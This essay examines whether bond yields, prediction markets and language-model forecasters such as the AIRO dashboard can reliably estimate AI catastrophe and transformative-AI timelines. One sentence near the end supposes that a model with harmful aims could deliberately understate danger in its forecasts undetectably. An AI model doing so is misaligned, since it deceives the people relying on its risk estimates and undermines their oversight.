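r ≈ ρ + p + γg − ½γ²s²

Here ρ measures impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and s is the uncertainty about that growth. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With γ = 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds 16 percentage points to the interest rate, while a 5% yearly chance of extinction adds five points. Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save more as a precaution.

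Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

Low rates are much better evidence against near-certainty than against a moderate chance. Suppose there is a probability q that, within 30 years, AI causes extinction or such abundance that nobody needs the money, and nothing changes otherwise. A 30-year bond then loses a share q of its value, which raises its yearly yield by −ln(1 − q)/30:

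| Chance within 30 years | Addition to the 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.10 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

An investor could miss a 20% chance among the other influences on interest rates, but not a 90% chance. Bond yields also can't settle the dispute from the 2022 tournament, where experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 75 years, that difference amounts to less than 0.04 percentage points of yield.

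Forecasters on Metaculus seem far more confident than bond investors. Since autumn 2023 they have put the chance of human-level machine intelligence before 2040 above 95%. The two forecasts are compatible if investors expect such machines but doubt that they will cause explosive growth or extinction. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration held the same view.

The efficient-market argument is weakest for extinction. As with the contract on extinction, an investor who correctly thinks the market underestimates the risk may not profit. The investor can bet on rising interest rates, but will make money only if other investors come to agree before extinction occurs.

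Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. If it means more of the same goods, an extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty. But if it means new products, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people may want to save more to afford them, and interest rates need not rise.

Competition for wealth could instead raise interest rates before transformative AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Even moderate versions of that assumption produce substantially higher rates beforehand. Historical data give some support to a link between growth and interest rates. A later version of Chow and colleagues' paper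 finds that countries with higher expected or realised growth tend to have higher real interest rates, although earlier studies using other measures found a weak or even negative relationship.

### What happened to yields when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how interest rates changed around AI news, rather than how high they were. The 2026 revision uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The formula predicts that yields would rise if investors took these releases as signs of faster growth or a greater danger of extinction.

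Bond yields fell around the release of new AI models, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model.

Andrews and Farboodi also used Metaculus to sort the releases. After 17 of them, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI had moved earlier, and after 13 it had moved later. They then checked whether chance could explain the falls in yields. One test compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Another shifted the yield data backwards and forwards in time. These are the p-values, corrected for the number of bonds they examined:

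| Releases | 15 days either side, random dates | 15 days, shifted data | 30 days either side, random dates | 30 days, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is good for the releases that brought forecasts forward and weaker for all releases together. With the study's baseline 30-day window, the result for all 30 releases falls short of the usual 0.05 significance threshold. The windows also overlap, with an average trading day falling into more than two of them, so separating the releases' effects requires assuming that they add up.

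Other news could explain part of the pattern. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping any single date barely changes the result, but dropping certain groups of two or three removes its statistical significance. However, the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, and yields also fell around the 2025 releases that brought forecasts forward, which makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke.

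### Why good news about AI might lower interest rates

In a simple version of the theory, the average release lowered either investors' expectations of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because Andrews and Farboodi set γ to 2.

These numbers are hard to believe. If the effects of all 30 releases accumulated, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by about 2.9 percentage points. Investors would therefore have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, which amounts to a 59% chance over 30 years. A falling chance of extreme outcomes also can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would both become worthless after such an outcome, so a change in its probability should not change the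 ratio of their prices, but the ratio did change at longer maturities.

Economists have proposed explanations in which AI can raise growth and still lower interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by Maresca in which the gains go to people who own shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer. In another model, the gains go to wealthy households that save most of them, and the extra savings push rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also argue that falling yields need not mean lower expectations of growth, because faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. However, the price of insurance against a US default mostly did not change around the time of the releases, which is evidence against this explanation.

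A newer paper, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), gives some support to explanations based on who receives the gains. It found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run or license, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This may be because closed models concentrate profits among shareholders, while open ones spread the benefits more widely. But the test is not independent of the original study, because it uses the same kind of data from the same few years. Andrews and Farboodi also report that their own results remained similar after they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open.

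The release studies weaken the inference Chow and colleagues drew from low rates. Bond investors seem to react to AI news, but if news of faster progress can lower yields, low yields are not good evidence that investors expect slow progress.

### What an accuracy record for AI markets would need

Prices and platform forecasts have had mixed success on AI questions. In 2025, Metaculus and Manifold were more confident than LEAP's experts that AI would solve a Millennium problem before 2030, and the proofs suggest the platforms were closer to right about the mathematics. But in July 2026, four months before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, Metaculus forecasters still expected that to happen in the 2040s.

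Prices for similar events can also differ widely. The play-money market *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* at one point gave a 55% chance of a solution from 2025 to 2029, while another Manifold market gave 31% in July 2025 for a solution before 2030. Different dates and rules may explain some of the gap. Traders had no strong reason to close the rest of it because there was little money in either market.

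A few famous cases can't show how accurate prices usually are. A fair test would use the price of every contract on a list drawn up in advance, each taken at a fixed time before its deadline. Comparing the accuracy of those prices with that of a simple trend and of a panel answering identically worded questions would show whether trading improves the forecasts. Real-money and play-money markets would need separate scores. So would short and long contracts, because prices are distorted more when money is tied up for longer.

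For rare events, the list of contracts would have to be long. If contracts priced at 3 cents have a 0.5% chance of paying out, it takes about 140 independent contracts, on average, for the results to favour 0.5% over 3% by 10 to 1. AI contracts are rarely independent, since one new model can settle a dozen of them at once.

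## Language models as forecasters of catastrophe

Markets and panels need people with time or money to spare, but a language model can forecast without them. It will also answer questions that no exchange would list, such as how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing language models' forecasts of global catastrophe. Language models had already replaced the security experts in eight of SaferAI's nine cyberattack models.

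### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) is a dashboard of forecasts from four language models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), it uses the eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. AIRO runs weekly, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model does its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts.

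AIRO uses LEAP's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity. The models forecast the chance of such an event over periods from six months to the end of the century, along with the chance that AI enables the disempowerment of humanity. They also forecast the cumulative harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. Deaths, illness or economic damage can each meet the thresholds for this harm, one of which is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. Because the harm is cumulative, many smaller losses might add up to a threshold without any single disaster, as in MIT's survey.

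On 10 September the models put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.01% within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. The yearly risk they expect from late 2027 to 2030 is thus about 14 times the risk in the first year. For 2030 the institute gives the LEAP experts' forecast as 0.3%, which is not far off, but the two groups differ more about later dates:

| Catastrophe | AIRO, by 2050 | LEAP experts, by 2050 | AIRO, by 2100 | LEAP experts, by 2100 |
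|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 6% | 2% | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause | 8.5% | 4.2% | 19% | 10% |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives a rough estimate of the risk from everything except AI. For 2050 that is 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts, so nearly all the disagreement is about AI. Part of the disagreement may come from timing, because the experts answered in May and June and the models answered two days after the Navier–Stokes proof. AIRO's 12.3% for 2100 is very close to the 12% that experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The models may have reached a similar view on their own, or they may have taken that number from their training data or a web search.

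For 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest of the four forecasts (1.5%) and GPT-6 Astra the highest (7.5%). The median was 6%, so the middle two forecasts add up to 12%. Neither can exceed 7.5%, so both are at least 4.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agree, and Opus 5 is far below them.

AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecasts the best Epoch score six months ahead, then gives the risk if the score turns out higher or lower. When the models assumed a score at their own 75th percentile, the forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. These conditional forecasts are probably AIRO's least reliable output. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tested language models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that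 the models were still worse at this than top superforecasters.

### Likely parity on ForecastBench

The institute trusts such forecasts mainly because AI does well on questions whose answers become known. Its benchmark, ForecastBench, takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from markets and forecasting platforms. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to every event on a list, all of which then happened, would also score 68.9. That is much better than guessing but far from certainty.

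In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. A test of the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41, so the data give little reason to think it was less accurate. This does not show that the two are equally accurate, and the institute called parity only "likely".

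The result also concerns different systems from those in AIRO. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines forecasts from several models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, calls such a program a "scaffold". AIRO's models also have search tools, but they could be more or less accurate than Cassi's system on ordinary questions.

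### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to ForecastBench's comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last took part in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. The AI systems keep improving and answer different questions, so the institute that runs ForecastBench has to adjust scores statistically for question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent adds that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

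The company also doubts that the questions test judgment. One "market" question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which has little in common with a novel geopolitical crisis. The AI may also be copying market prices. Forecasters see a recent price with each of these questions, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much seeing market prices improves forecasting scores on ForecastBench. The benchmark's baseline models, which have no search tools, scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to doing so, scoring about five points more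 than copying the price would have, but the superforecasters had also seen the prices.

This matters more for catastrophes than for football, because nobody can run a useful market on human extinction. A model forecasting extinction therefore has no informative price to start from, and ForecastBench's market scores are weak evidence of how well a model forecasts without one.

Metaculus answers some of the other objections, because its professionals and bots forecast the same new questions in the same season. Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus's finding that professionals led "by a large margin". That was true until mid-2025, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, shows how quickly the lead shrank:

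| Season | Professionals' lead over the best bots, points per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead in the comparison between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could really be about six points better, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professionals also use language models in their research, so the human team had some help from AI.

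The two comparisons suggest that the best AI systems are probably now about as good as top human forecasters on short-term questions. Good Judgment is right that a team of superforecasters who debate and update their forecasts might do better than either test shows.

### Why the skill may not carry over

Language models learn from what people have written, including published forecasts of AI risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment:

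| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The models agree far more than the researchers do with one another. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of human writing, shaped by how companies trained the models. If so, the narrow range is a sign of common sources, not evidence that the risk is well understood, and AIRO doesn't independently confirm the human panels' forecasts.

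Pooling forecasts from several models helps less when the models make similar errors. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, four models provide as much information as about 1.2 independent ones (4/(1 + 3 × 0.8)). Using all 241 of Kauk's models would raise that only to 1.25. The true correlation is unknown, but AIRO's four models came from two companies. Some builders of Metaculus bots add a model from another company because its mistakes are less like the others'.

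Outcomes do little to correct these errors, because the events almost never happen. If there is no AI catastrophe by the end of 2030, that will favour the LEAP experts' 0.3% over AIRO's 0.47% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.002 to 1. Habits that help bots win tournaments may also make their forecasts of rare events worse. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the winning bots kept their forecasts within set limits, and these bots tended to score higher than the other winners. A 1% floor worsens a bot's Brier score by at most 0.0001 when an event doesn't happen, but it prevents the bot from forecasting as low as AIRO's 0.01%.

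More capable models can also be worse at forecasting extremes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) examined quantities that grow ever faster until something changes, such as the number of cases in an epidemic. The more capable models detected the growth better and raised their high-end forecasts further. This made their forecasts more accurate when the outcome was extreme but less accurate when it was not, which was more common. Many forecasting benchmarks don't reveal this problem because they score forecasts on a single yes-or-no threshold.

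AIRO's models are also forecasting the behaviour of systems like themselves. This could be an advantage. Kauk cites evidence that models can partly predict which questions they will get right, but also research that finds their self-knowledge unreliable. A company could train its models to play down or stress the danger. A model with harmful aims might have a reason to give low estimates, and readers could not detect this from the forecast alone.

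AIRO's numbers will be hard to compare over time as its models change. Kauk found that the typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. As stronger models replace the current four, the dashboard's estimate could rise even if nothing in the world has changed. Running the old and new models side by side for a few months would help separate the effect of changing models from the effect of events.

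AI forecasters have shared human forecasters' bias about AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it went on to solve two.

### What cheap forecasts make possible

Alexander points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model does a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic. A year earlier, de Neufville had thought such systems could not compete with the best human forecasters.

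Asking a language model the same question several times costs little, and averaging the answers reduces random error, though not errors that recur in every run. Kauk asked each model the same question five times, making more than 3,000 calls in a single day. On a scale where 1 means no random variation between runs, the reliability of the answers was 0.54 for one run and 0.85 for the average of five.

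Using a language model also makes consistency checks practical. Suppose a model puts the risk by 2030 at 0.47%, and at 0.60% if the Epoch score is above the model's own median forecast. Scores above and below that median are equally likely under the model's forecast, so the two conditional risks must average 0.47%, and the risk given a lower score should be 0.34%. The biosecurity panel failed a similar test when its estimate more than doubled under an assumption close to what its members already expected. Organisers can seldom call 77 people back to resolve a contradiction, but they can put hundreds of related questions to a model in an afternoon and ask it to reconsider inconsistent answers. A model could still pass every check with all its probabilities of disaster ten times too low.

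Asking language models many related questions could also help researchers study cause and effect. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, more than any human panel would work through. To test whether models can handle such questions, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe what follows. This gives them correct answers to causal questions, which they can't get from history, although skill at the game may not carry over to the real world.

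Weekly updates would also prevent the stale forecasts seen on Metaculus before the Riemann proof, but only if the models draw the right conclusions from the news.

### A 0.05% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis

A Claude model's forecast of that proof was badly wrong. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated" for the level of effort involved. The logarithmic score for Claude's forecast would be −7.6, compared with −5.3 for a forecast of 0.5%.

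Claude later judged that its biggest error in the forecast was failing to treat the question itself as evidence. People seldom ask whether a 167-year-old hypothesis will be proved within a particular 40 days unless something has prompted them, such as an existing proof. Suppose someone is 100 times as likely to ask if there is a proof as if there isn't. The odds of a proof then rise from about 1:2,000 to 1:20, and the probability from 0.05% to 4.8%. For the probability to reach 50%, they would have to be about 2,000 times as likely to ask.

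The clue explains only part of the failure, because 0.05% was too low even without it. At a constant rate, a 0.05% chance every 40 days would take about 150 years to add up to an even chance of a proof. Metaculus's out-of-date median of 2035 implies roughly 0.8% for a 40-day window, which is 17 times as high and above the level that Claude dismissed. Terence Tao's suggestion of 2050 implies about 0.3%. A forecaster who expected the rate to rise later could go somewhat lower, but AI's other proofs that autumn were a reason to go higher. Mowshowitz found other mistakes in the reasoning and thought the confidence was unjustified.

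AIRO asks the same questions every week whether or not anything has happened, so reading them for clues would be of little use. It might even make forecasts worse if a model took a routine question about an epidemic as a sign that one had begun. To test forecasting skill fairly, organisers should remove such clues by fixing the questions and dates in advance.

This was one exchange, and people shared it because it was so wrong, so it can't show how often Claude makes such errors. It does show that a model can very confidently give a tiny probability without a good basis. AIRO's forecast of an AI catastrophe within 12 months is even smaller, at 0.01%. If the true figure were 17 times higher, at 0.17%, the year would still almost certainly pass without a catastrophe.
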